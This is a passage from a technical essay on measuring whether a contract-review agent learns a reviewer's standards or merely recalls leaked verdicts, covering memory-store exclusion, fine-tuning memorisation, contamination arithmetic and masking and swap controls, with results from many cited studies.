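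Contamination is also harder to detect in an archive. A copy of a public benchmark often has a recognisable name and sits on a known site, but the reviewer's verdict on Norvane may be in an email with the subject "Tuesday". The detector for explicit answers requires the question's exact wording next to the correct answer, so it would miss a message like "we passed on the hosting people".

The employer owns the agent's whole memory store and can decide what it contains before the test begins, whereas nobody can remove every copy of a benchmark from the web.

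### Building the store from permitted records

Listing what may go into the store is safer than listing what must stay out. Jin and colleagues held out 12 Kaggle competitions and let their system learn from 148 others, none of which the 12 could have influenced. This was more complicated than a date cut-off, but it let them keep more material. The system had read-only access to the 148 competitions, and the researchers blocked 1,985 web address patterns found in the test competitions' materials. Each stored piece of advice came with a record of its supporting passages, so an auditor could trace it to its source.

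The employer could first give every record a matter number that links a contract to its drafts, emails, reviews and saved versions. The employer would then leave out of the store every matter that includes a held-out contract, along with any record elsewhere that cites one. Software should write the memos and folder summaries only after this step, because otherwise they will contain traces of the excluded records.

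Excluding an email can deprive the agent of a standard it would have in normal use. For example, an email that announces a general policy on liability may mention Norvane in passing. Removing only the sentence about Norvane would be better, if somebody has time to do it.

A memory can still be useful after strict exclusion. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the stored advice raised the agent's average score from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. One test task was to forecast the electricity use and production of Estonian customers. The advice for that type of task came from four competitions unrelated to energy, and the average error fell from 228 to 65. This is good evidence that an agent can benefit from past work without access to the answer, though it comes from machine-learning contests rather than one person's judgments.

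### Freezing the store

An agent with memory usually also writes to it. If the agent reviews the Norvane agreement on Monday and the reviewer corrects its work, a second run on Tuesday may retrieve the correction. So each run should start from the same frozen copy of the memory, and the employer should discard whatever the agent adds to it during the run.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a benchmark of privacy risks, rebuilds the agent's memory for every trial. The memory software starts with an empty store, takes in past sessions in date order and then retrieves at most five items. The researchers also run each task without any history as a control, which serves the same purpose as running the contract agent without its checklist.

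If a test measures whether an agent improves as it works, the store has to change between cases. *EvoWeave* (2026) describes reasonable rules for this. All the memory systems it compares start empty and see the same tasks in the same order. No agent attempts a task twice, separate runs share no memory, and the official evaluator's output never enters the store. The contract agent would also need a rule about order, because an early case can influence a later one. If the reviewer refused a renewal because of what had happened with Norvane, the agent should not see the renewal before the Norvane case.

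### Logging what the agent retrieved

The employer can never be certain that exclusion is complete, so it also needs a log of every query, the records returned and their rank, and the text that reached the prompt. Without this log, leaks are hard to count afterwards. For the commercial agents, Wang and colleagues could see only visited addresses, summaries and final answers, so they had to search the visited pages for answers by hand.

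*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a scale for judging such logs. A score of 0 means there is no sign that the agent could reach the answer. A score of 1 means it could reach material it wasn't meant to have, but the material may not have been useful. A score of 2 means the material was clearly off limits but not enough to pass the task. A score of 3 means the agent read the answer and passed because of it. For the contract agent, an email saying that the client dislikes the indemnity might score 1 or 2. The email announcing the refusal would score 3 if the agent then gave the right verdict because of it.

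A language model can do the first reading if it is given the correct verdict, but a person should check a sample, including runs the model marked clean. When Wang and colleagues compared their detector with human judgments on 160 questions, every explicit leak it reported was real, but it missed about one in six. Even a correct score of 3 depends on a judgment about why the agent succeeded. Masking tests that judgment directly by removing the matching records and running the case again.

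Even if the log shows no leaks, it covers only the searches the agent made, and a differently worded query might find one next time. Before the test, the employer can use the agent's search to look up each held-out contract, then the supplier's name and the main disputed clauses, and have someone read the top 20 results. This takes some hours for 100 contracts, but it finds leaks while the employer can still remove them.

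### What to report

Yan and colleagues' contamination statement is a useful model because it lists the kinds of overlap it rules out, which makes it much easier to check than a general assurance that the test was clean. They report that their training data shares no users, conversations, sessions, queries, answers or supporting evidence with the evaluation benchmarks. They used one benchmark's software to generate training conversations, and they explain that these were new conversations, not the released test ones.

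The statement concerns the data used to train the agent, not the store it searches during the test. The store in their experiments has to contain the evidence, because the benchmarks test whether an agent can find it. An employer testing whether an agent has learned a reviewer's standards needs a statement about the store as well:

> We removed every record from the matters of the 100 test contracts, and every record elsewhere that cites them, before generating any summaries. Every run started from the same copy of the store, and we discarded anything the agent wrote. We logged all retrieved text and found a test contract's verdict in 3 of the 100 runs.

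The three leaks show that the exclusion missed something. The employer should trace each leak to its record, remove that record and anything derived from it, and repeat all 100 runs, since the same record may have affected other cases.

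## What does fine-tuning on a person's archive leave in the model?

The employer can search a memory store for the Norvane verdict and delete what turns up, but can't do this with fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning software feeds the model the archive piece by piece and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text better. Afterwards, the reviewer's habits, decisions and sentences exist in the model only as small changes to millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which changes came from which contract.

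### Habits, facts and passages

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim, factual and stylistic memorisation. A model that has memorised the Norvane review verbatim can reproduce its comment on clause 9.2 word for word. A model that has memorised the facts can state, in any wording, that the reviewer refused the agreement over liability. Stylistic memorisation covers form without content, such as a habit of opening every comment with "We would need". None of these is the same as learning a standard, which the model must be able to apply to new contracts.

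Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, so that no model could already know them. Before training, the models could complete almost none of these documents exactly. After repeated passes, they reproduced the training documents word for word, but almost none of the held-out ones. They also got better at answering questions about the invented events, though some of that improvement may have come from learning what the fictional answers tended to look like. Training on more varied documents helped more with the questions than training on bare lists of facts, which helped least.

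Removing only the reviews of held-out contracts is no safer for fine-tuning than for a memory store, because the model may still learn the verdicts as facts from emails and memos.

### Why repetition favours copying

Training text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, fine-tuning tries to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Learning the reviewer's general habits lowers the loss on every review. But the loss on a passage reaches zero only when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, which means it knows the passage by heart. Once the model has learned the habits, further passes over the same text can lower the loss mainly by teaching it the exact wording.

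Word-for-word recall can appear quite suddenly. If the model gives each token of a 50-token comment a probability of 0.5, it produces the whole comment about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 0.98 per token, it does so in about 36 per cent of attempts. A verdict is only a token or two long, so the model may well learn the verdict before it can recite the comment.

Repeating a document in the archive has much the same effect as adding training passes. If the reviewer pasted one comment into five successive yearly agreements, four passes over the archive will show the model that comment 20 times. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, varied the number of copies while keeping the total amount of training text fixed. They fine-tuned small GPT-2 models for ten passes on scientific papers, generated 1,000 samples from each model and ran plagiarism-detection software on them.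 When they adjusted all the weights and each paper appeared 20 times, the software found paraphrased training text in more than half of the samples. Each paper was seen 200 times, far more than most reviews would be, but stock comments could come closer. Removing repeats before training reduces this risk.

The archive's share of the training data may matter too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed one part fiction with 19 parts ordinary web text. When fiction made up half or all of the data, the models seemed to memorise it verbatim without a visible period of generalisation first. People who fine-tune a model on one person's archive often use little other data.

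### Small adapters for one person

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + αBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the change. The rank r is small. At rank 16, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 131,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million.

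An adapter has little capacity, so it should copy less, and in several experiments it did. Wang and Li found almost no plagiarism from LoRA models, even with 20 copies of each paper. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoRA cut memorisation by a factor of up to ten in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its main setting was federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation increases with the adapter's rank and then levels off.

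However, Wang and Li let their models write freely, without asking about any particular paper, and looked for resemblances afterwards. Someone testing the contract agent gives it the whole Norvane agreement, which is a much stronger cue.

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested recall of personal facts directly. He trained a separate adapter for each of 50 invented people, with ranks up to 128 and 20 passes over a 30-turn conversation, and then asked about facts from the conversation. The adapters answered 73.7 per cent of the questions correctly, according to the paper's results table (the introduction gives 56.3 per cent). The same model without an adapter answered 3.3 per cent correctly. The people and conversations were synthetic and the training was heavy, but this is good evidence that a small adapter can store particular facts about one person.

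Deng also asked about things the person had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. Only 8.7 per cent of the adapters' answers correctly stated that the subject had not come up. This rose to 53.3 per cent when the prompt included instructions for such cases, while a retrieval system with the same instructions reached 99 per cent. So the employer can't find out whether the training data included Norvane by asking the agent, because it may generate a false memory of a contract that wasn't in the data.

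Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, looked for memorisation in a different way and found none. They trained rank-8 adapters on researchers' past abstracts and had the models write abstracts from titles. For 20 researchers, the average word overlap with the real abstract was 0.261, both for titles in the adapter's training data and for held-out titles. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, although overlap across a whole abstract could hide the recall of a single fact. The result doesn't contradict Deng's, because the adapters were much smaller than Deng's largest ones and the task was different.

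The employer could make the same comparison between the 300 contracts in the training data and the 100 held-out ones. Much higher agreement on the training contracts would suggest that the adapter has memorised verdicts. Equal agreement is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the adapter memorises little or that the held-out contracts were also in the training data.

A private adapter may also contain less that is specific to its user than its name suggests. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained separately for different users. In a new user's adapter, 32 directions learned from other users' adapters, 0.8 per cent of the available dimensions, accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the changes, measured by their squared size. The researchers then built a system in which users share almost all the trained weights and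 each has only eight numbers of their own. On six classification, rating and writing tasks, it did better than private adapters with 4.19 million numbers per user.

Eight 32-bit numbers hold 256 bits, too few for a list of 400 verdicts with three equally likely outcomes, which would take about 634 bits. The system could still leak, because it also reads the user's history when it handles a request. But the small capacity suggests that a model can gain a good deal from a person's archive without storing passages from it in weights specific to that person.

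### Why nobody can delete one case

Someone who finds a leaked line in a checklist can delete it without changing the other lines, but in a model's weights, each training example can change many numbers, and each number reflects many examples. *User as Engram* (2026) trained adapters on facts about 20 users and then measured how well the model predicted unrelated text. The error more than tripled on average, and it increased for 17 of the 20 users. The training was intense, with 1,500 steps for each fact, so ordinary fine-tuning may do less damage. A rival method that confined each user's facts to a few separate weights left the predictions almost unchanged, and it might also make leaks easier to remove.

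Deng switched off a group of weights in the upper layers of each adapter. The adapters' accuracy on questions about real facts then fell by 20 percentage points, while they became 33 points better at recognising facts that weren't there. The change affected everything the adapter had learned about the person, so it would be no use for removing Norvane alone.

The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the case. This is fairly easy with an adapter, which is a separate file that the employer can delete. After full fine-tuning, the employer has to go back to a copy of the original model. Both approaches require an exact list of the training documents, which is best made before training starts.

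### The Dennett model

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early attempt to imitate one person by fine-tuning. In March 2022 the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, then the most powerful model OpenAI offered, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who supplied the texts. They divided the archive, about three million tokens, into 1,828 segments and ran four passes over them, as OpenAI recommended.

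The researchers then put ten new questions to Dennett on themes from his work, including consciousness, free will and God. He wrote his answers before the model produced any. They collected four answers from the model to each question and discarded others, some for being too short, one for describing Dennett in the third person and one for being potentially offensive, but none for being unconvincing. Participants saw Dennett's answer among the model's four and had to pick his, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

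| Participants | Number | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary online participants | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to reach at least 80 per cent. On whether a robot could have beliefs, 11 of the 25 experts chose one of the model's answers and only five chose Dennett's.

This was an impressive result for a 2022 model, but an answer that is hard to distinguish from Dennett's may still misstate his views. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that some outputs were far from anything Dennett would endorse. The experts also rated his own answers as much more like him, giving them 3.73 on a five-point scale and the model's answers 2.34.

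The questions were new, so the model can't have memorised Dennett's answers to them. But he had discussed their subjects throughout the training texts, and the model could have done well by recalling what he had already said.

### What copying checks find and miss

Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked for copying in two ways. They first ran Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, on all the answers, with the training texts added to its database. It reported 5 per cent similarity overall and flagged no passage as similar to the training texts.

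Because Turnitin's method is secret, they also ran a simple search that anyone can repeat. They removed punctuation and capital letters, then looked for every string of six or more words that the model's answers shared with the training texts. They found 21 such strings in 3,240 words of output. The longest had 11 words and included the title of a new book. Most of the others were stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question".

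The researchers ran the same search on Dennett's own answers, which is a sensible baseline because people repeat themselves. His 745 words contained a few matches, mostly involving the title of a famous paper on frogs' vision. The model's answers had 124 different five-word matches, about 38 per thousand words, and Dennett's had 18, about 24 per thousand. The model used Dennett's favourite phrases more often than he did, but it didn't recite long passages. An employer could use the same baseline for the contract agent by counting how often the reviewer's newest comments repeat old ones.

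These checks can miss recall that uses new words. In one answer about free will, the model wrote, as Dennett, that he was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, "which will appear next year". The book came out in 2003. None of the 21 shared strings comes from this answer, so the search did not flag it. But the model was almost certainly drawing on something written before 2003, because it could hardly have inferred that the book was forthcoming.

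An out-of-date remark like this reveals recall, but a recalled opinion usually contains no such clue. The experts' favourite answer on free will, which the model also wrote, distinguished between types of freedom. Philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will is compatible with physical determinism commonly make this distinction. The model may have taken it from one of his books, from other philosophers or from a more general grasp of his position, and counting shared words can't show which.

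The problem is worse for contracts. A long match between the agent's comments and an old review is good evidence of recall, but a verdict such as "refuse" is too short for a match to show recall, and the agent can easily reword the reasons.

### Showing the model part of a case

Another approach is to withhold part of the test case and see whether the model supplies it anyway. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics benchmarks. They gave a model only the first part of a problem and measured how often it reproduced the rest exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

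These are the results when the models saw the first 60 per cent of each problem:

| Model | Benchmark | Exact completion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

MATH-500 had been public for years. The version of LiveMathBench used was newer than the Qwen model, so its problems can't have been in the training data. The contrast is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, since skill at mathematics doesn't help anyone guess the second half of a question. When shown 80 per cent of each problem, though, both models completed 5 per cent of LiveMathBench exactly, presumably because some endings are easy to guess from that much text.

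Contracts need a different cut because much of their text is standard wording that any capable model can continue, and the disputed clause may be in the first 60 per cent. The employer should stop each contract just before the disputed clause and ask the model for the verdict. In a separate test, the employer can show the model the whole contract with the first 60 per cent of the reviewer's comments, then compare its continuation with the remaining comments. The employer must switch off the memory store and checklist for both tests, or the agent may look up the answer.

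The essential control is to run the same test on the model before fine-tuning, because with only three possible verdicts a model will often be right by luck, and other parts of a contract may hint at trouble. Fine-tuning can also improve the guesses without any recall of particular contracts. If the reviewer sends back most contracts, the model will learn to answer "send it back". So the employer also needs some contracts that were certainly not in the training data, such as ones that arrived afterwards. Testing contracts that certainly were in the training data helps check whether the test can detect recall at all.

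Suppose the employer runs the verdict test on 100 contracts of each type and gets these results:

| Contracts, each cut before the disputed clause | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 50 | 85 |
| Held out | 50 | 83 |
| Received after training | 50 | 64 |

The model's rise from 50 to 64 on new contracts came from knowing the reviewer's tendencies. The held-out contracts look much more like the training contracts than like the new ones, so their verdicts have probably leaked. Getting about 64 of the held-out contracts right would have been reassuring but not conclusive, because the disputed clause itself may trigger recall of a stored verdict.

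### What the base model had already read

The control has a weakness when the person has published work. The model the employer starts from may already have been trained on that work but not reproduce it until someone fine-tunes the model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found this with novels and other books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on an author's books and measured how much of that author's other books the models then reproduced. They counted a word as reproduced if it was part of a run of at least five words that matched the original text.

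Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 per cent of a book by this measure, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the three models reproduced about 35 per cent on average, although none of the test books was in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone raised the figure for books by other authors to about 49 per cent. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so the reproduced text must have come from the models' original training.

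Most matches were only five to nine words long, and the researchers pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, so a typical output contained far less copied text than these averages suggest. But some matches exceeded 460 words, which is too long to be coincidental.

Wu and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Further training with random rewards, which carry no information about the problems, raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 but did not reliably improve its performance on newly generated arithmetic. They conclude that the training helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

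An employer could therefore see the agent complete none of the held-out items before fine-tuning and many afterwards, and wrongly blame the fine-tuning data. To check, the employer can fine-tune the same base model on another reviewer's archive. If that model also completes the held-out items, the base model had probably already memorized them.

Private contract reviews are unlikely to have been in a base model's training data, but the reviewer's articles, published templates and publicly filed contracts may well have been. Leaving these out of the fine-tuning data doesn't mean the model hasn't seen them. The Dennett study has the same problem. GPT-3 had trained on web pages and books, and the experiment didn't include GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the imitation came from the 1,828 segments.

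### How a leak in the weights changes a score

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, tested the effect of such exposure on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from past choices. They used LoRA to train a language model, Vicuna-7B, on data that included part of a benchmark. They built the same recommenders on the original and contaminated models and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks something a user liked above something the user didn't (0.5 if it guesses at random).

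Training on a random 10 per cent of MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings, raised the AUC of three recommenders by 14 to 25 per cent. The largest increase was from 0.70 to 0.88. Training on unrelated data, such as news clicks and beauty products, lowered the AUC of the same three by 12 to 26 per cent. Training on both kinds of data together raised scores in seven of 14 comparisons across two benchmarks and lowered them in the other seven.

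Recall of test answers can't explain all of the largest gain that Zhang and colleagues report from leaked benchmark data, though they call these gains spurious. If the leaked ratings were spread evenly over the dataset, they included about a tenth of the test ratings. Perfect recall of those would affect 19 per cent of the pairs used to compute the AUC, raising it from 0.70 to about 0.76. Most of the remaining gain may have come from ordinary learning about the films and users. Repeating the experiment with the same amount of MovieLens data but no test ratings would have separated the two effects.

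The exact figures from the mixed experiment may also be unreliable, because the AUC after contamination is 0.7823 in four of the 14 comparisons, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The general pattern is still plausible, and an archive is usually a mixture too. If the employer fine-tunes on the held-out reviews together with years of unrelated messages, the leaked verdicts may raise agreement while the messages lower it, so a disappointing score doesn't prove that the test was uncontaminated.

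## How much of an agreement score comes from recall?

Knowing which test cases leaked doesn't tell us how much the leaks raised the score. Suppose nobody cleaned the contract agent's memory before the test, and the agent agreed with the reviewer on 82 of the 100 held-out reviews. An audit then finds that 30 of the 100 have a match in memory, meaning a copy or near-duplicate stored with its verdict. The agent agreed on 29 of those 30 and on 53 of the other 70.

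### The mixture formula

The overall score is an average of the scores on leaked and clean cases, weighted by how many there are of each:

observed agreement = c·r + (1 − c)·a

Here c is the share of test cases that leaked, r is the agent's agreement on those cases, and a is its agreement on the clean ones. In the example c is 0.30, r is 29/30 or 0.967, and a is 53/70 or 0.757, which gives 0.82. The clean-only score is simply a, 75.7 per cent. Subtracting it from the raw score leaves

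c(r − a)

which is 6.3 points here. The clean score rests on only 70 contracts, so it is imprecise. Its 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 65 to 84 per cent.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the same quantity the estimated performance gain. They computed it for 13 public benchmarks whose wording overlapped with models' training data. For the largest model they tested, the gap was 18 points on a set of programming problems and 25 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But on two other benchmarks, there was no meaningful gap even though up to about half the items overlapped with the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) similarly reports that an estimated 52 per cent contamination had virtually no effect on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed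 into Google. So a large c proves little by itself, because if the agent does equally well on clean cases, r equals a and the gap is zero.

Also, r is not always close to 100 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA answers leaked in Wang and colleagues' study. Their counts imply that the search agent got about 95 per cent of the leaked cases right and 85 per cent of the rest, so the gap between its overall score and its score on the unleaked cases was about 2.4 points. On a harder benchmark, the agent found explicit answers to only 23 questions and still got six of them wrong.

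### Repeated cases may be easier

The 6.3-point gap would be entirely due to recall only if the 30 matched contracts were as hard as the other 70. They may well be easier, because a contract with a near-duplicate on file is often a standard agreement that comes in every year. The agent might have judged most of those correctly without the precedent. But if people mostly saved copies of difficult contracts, the gap would understate recall. Singh and colleagues accept that comparing full and clean scores shows only a correlation.

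The gap may also be due to chance. Singh and colleagues divide it by the standard error of the clean score, which gives about 1.4 here, short of the usual threshold of about 2. But that calculation treats the 70 clean contracts as a separate sample, although they make up most of the 100. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) avoids this problem by removing the contaminated items, then repeatedly removing the same number of items at random to see how often the score falls as far. If the employer removed 30 contracts at random, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of the score falling to 75.7 per cent or lower. The matched contracts therefore seem to differ from the others, but this test can't show whether the cause is recall or difficulty.

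### Masking the matching records

Masking separates the two by changing the memory and keeping the test cases. The employer removes every record that matches one of the 30 contracts and runs those contracts again. Suppose the agent now agrees on 25 of them. The total score is then 78 per cent, so recall accounts for 4 points. If m is the agreement on leaked cases after masking, here 25/30 or 0.833, the gap splits into two parts:

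c(r − a) = c(r − m) + c(m − a)

The first part is the 4 points lost when the records were removed. The second part is 2.3 points, because the agent does better on these 30 contracts than on the other 70 even without the matching records.

Four verdicts are too few to rule out chance. Even if those were the only changes, and all four went from right to wrong, chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all match. Running each contract several times, with and without the matches, reduces the noise from the agent's variability, but the result still depends on only 30 contracts.

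A more basic problem is that a matching record can also be legitimate evidence of the reviewer's standard. For example, last year's review may contain the reviewer's only explanation of why automatic renewal is a problem. If the agent fails after that review is removed, it may be because the agent lost access to the standard as well as the answer.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents spent 30 hours exploring a world of blocks and wrote what they learned in memory files. Nearly all of them discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. Its scores on three other goals did not change, which is good evidence that the erased text mattered for towers in particular. But the text described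 a useful method, and using it was not cheating.

The employer can therefore add a comparison in which it keeps the match for each of the 30 contracts and removes a different review where the reviewer applied the same standard. If removing the matches changes four verdicts and removing the comparable reviews changes none, the agent was probably relying on the stored answers. If both removals change about four, the agent was probably using the reviews as examples, and it would be wrong to attribute all 4 points to recall.

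Masking can also underestimate recall if the verdict survives in an email, the checklist or fine-tuned weights. Several records may support the same answer, so removing them one at a time may not change the answer even if the agent depends on them. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026), replacing one or two of the six items in a user's history changed accuracy by at most half a point, while replacing all six with a random user's items lowered it by 10 points. The employer should therefore remove all of a contract's matches together.

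### Running the agent with an empty memory

Suppose the same agent with an empty memory agrees with the reviewer on 70 of the 100 contracts. The full memory then seems to add 12 points. Masking removed 4 of them, so a third of the apparent gain was recall. The other 8 points came from something else in the memory, which may or may not be the reviewer's standards.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a gain from a stored lesson may come from any useful text copied from the earlier attempt, and that the result of removing the memory applies only to the configuration tested.

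Stored text can help even when it is unrelated to the task. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, had agents build models to forecast energy data. Each task began in a new session, and only notes that agents had written about earlier experiments carried over. Some runs had notes from the same series of tasks, some had notes from an unrelated series, and some had none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes improved the final result over no notes by about as much as the relevant ones did. Most comparisons were single runs, so the sizes of these improvements are uncertain. Still, if the contract agent beats its empty-memory score, that may be partly because having any set of old reviews leads it to check the indemnity and write in the right format.

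*MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of simulated doctors, uses mismatched past cases as a control. One run gives the agent relevant cases, another gives it mismatched ones, and a third gives it no memory. Both sets of cases come from the same frozen memory, with the same number of records and the same rule for shortening them. The contract agent could likewise get five of the reviewer's reviews that are unrelated to the current contract.

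An agent with an empty memory may also do worse than one that never had a memory. If its instructions say to follow precedent, it may spend most of its effort searching an empty store. Romanova and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of a user's past articles. The user's own history seemed to add 4.8 points when the baseline was the same model with the history hidden only at test time, but 2.3 points when the baseline was a model trained without any history. The fairer baseline for the contract agent is one with instructions suited to working without a memory.

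These comparisons can easily change both how an agent selects from its memory and how much of that memory it can reach. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) re-examined a memory test in which the better method seemed to find the required fact 68.7 percentage points more often than the worse one. The better method could search the whole history, while the other had only the last few items. When both had equal access, searching by relevance had an advantage of 15.5 points. An employer who compares an agent that searches the whole archive with one that has only the ten latest reviews would have the same problem.

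*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* uses four conditions to help locate the source of an effect: no history, the records the search returned, everything in the memory store, and the full original history. If the contract agent repeats a leaked verdict when it has the whole store but not in ordinary runs, the search missed the record.

### Giving the agent another person's memory

The next control replaces the reviewer's memory with a colleague's. If agreement falls, it is tempting to conclude that the difference is due to what is personal about the reviewer. But the colleague may handle employment contracts while the reviewer handles software, in which case the swap also changes the subject. Romanova and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. These are the news model's average accuracies over three training runs:

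| History available to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, hidden only at test time | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but only 2.3 points of that came from losing something useful. Most of the fall came from misleading the model, since a random history was 7.9 points worse than no history in a model trained to do without one. Subject matter also explains much of the fall. When the researchers gave the model only the category labels of past articles, swapping the user's labels for a random user's still produced 86 per cent of it. With replacement articles matched on both category and content, the user's own history improved accuracy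 by 0.9 points, and the true advantage may be zero.

They also found a form of recall that the swap can't distinguish from personalisation. In a separate experiment, the user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the model's training data, but only by 0.65 points for new users, which is within the margin of error. A familiar history may partly help the model identify the user, so that it can use what its weights already contain about them. An agent with both a fine-tuned adapter and a memory store could do the same with the reviewer.

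In *PRIME* (2025), the researchers replaced both carriers, a user's written profile and the adapter fine-tuned on that user, with those of other users who ranged from very similar to dissimilar. Every measure fell. They had also tried each question on two small models without any history, to select questions that require knowledge of the user. Both steps would be useful for the contract agent, but for the swap the employer would need a second reviewer who handles similar contracts. That colleague's memory may contain emails about the same contracts, so the employer would have to check it for leaks as well.

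### Swapping records and shuffling verdicts

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed set of swaps. Their system chooses which of a user's past records to add to a model's prompt and when to stop. They tested it on six tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark of personalised tasks such as tagging films, predicting the user's product ratings and writing headlines in the user's style.

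Before each search, a filter removes records that could leak the answer. It keeps only records strictly older than the test case, then drops the test case itself, records with the same source ID, exact duplicates, and near-duplicates whose embedding similarity exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on separate development data. If the filter works, c is close to zero, and the swaps measure what the user's other records contribute rather than how well the model copies an answer.

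The main swap replaced a user's record with records from other users. The replacements matched the original on everything known before the user acted: task, content, relevance to the current request, length and date. They were not matched on the action itself, such as the rating or headline, because that is what makes the record personal. Another control kept the user's own records but shuffled the actions among them.

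| Records in the prompt | Quality index | Gain over no records |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Matched, from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| The user's own, actions shuffled | 98.7 | 0.018 |
| The user's own, owner labels permuted | 98.6 | 0.011 |
| Random, from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

The right-hand column is the increase in the log-probability of the user's real answer, per token. A gain of 0.041 means the records made each token of that answer about 4 per cent more probable. Matched records from other users produced about three fifths of the same gain, so much of the benefit came from having a relevant example, whoever it belonged to.

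The share of the gain specific to the user is hard to estimate precisely from these figures, but it is probably between 40 and 90 per cent. The matched swap is designed to replace one record and keep the rest of the profile, so some of the gain that remained may still have come from the user. Another user's whole profile produced only an eighth of the gain, but its content was also less similar. The matched comparison also covers only the 87.5 per cent of records for which Liu and colleagues found good enough matches, and the records left out may be the user's most distinctive ones. It is unclear why the owner-label control removes most of the gain, since they describe it as changing only who is listed as the owner, not the records' contents.

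The average gain hides many cases in which memory made the output worse. When Liu and colleagues always put five records in the prompt, 23 per cent of the outputs were worse than they were with no records. The contract agent's 12-point gain may likewise consist of 20 verdicts that its memory corrected and 8 that it spoiled, so the employer should count both.

For the contract agent, the shuffling control would keep the reviewer's contracts but reassign their verdicts at random. This isolates the link between a contract and its verdict, since the subjects, vocabulary and overall proportion of refusals stay the same. Having only three verdicts weakens the control, because many shuffled records will still have the right one by chance. If the reviewer sends back 60 per cent of contracts, signs 30 per cent and refuses 10 per cent, that share will be about 46 per cent (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46).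 The reviewer's comments would also reveal the original verdict unless the employer moves them with the verdicts. And because shuffling supplies wrong verdicts, some of the fall in agreement may come from misleading the agent, as with a random user's history.

For leaked cases, the employer can test for recall more directly by changing only the verdict in the record that matches the test contract. If the agent then gives the false verdict, it is almost certainly copying from that record.

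### Changing the decisive fact

Shuffling makes the stored verdict wrong by changing the memory, but the employer can also make it wrong by changing the contract. Suppose the reviewer refused the Norvane agreement only because it had uncapped liability. The employer adds a cap of 200 per cent of annual fees, which the reviewer normally accepts, and changes nothing else. An agent that has learned the reviewer's standard should now sign, while one that relies on the old verdict will refuse again.

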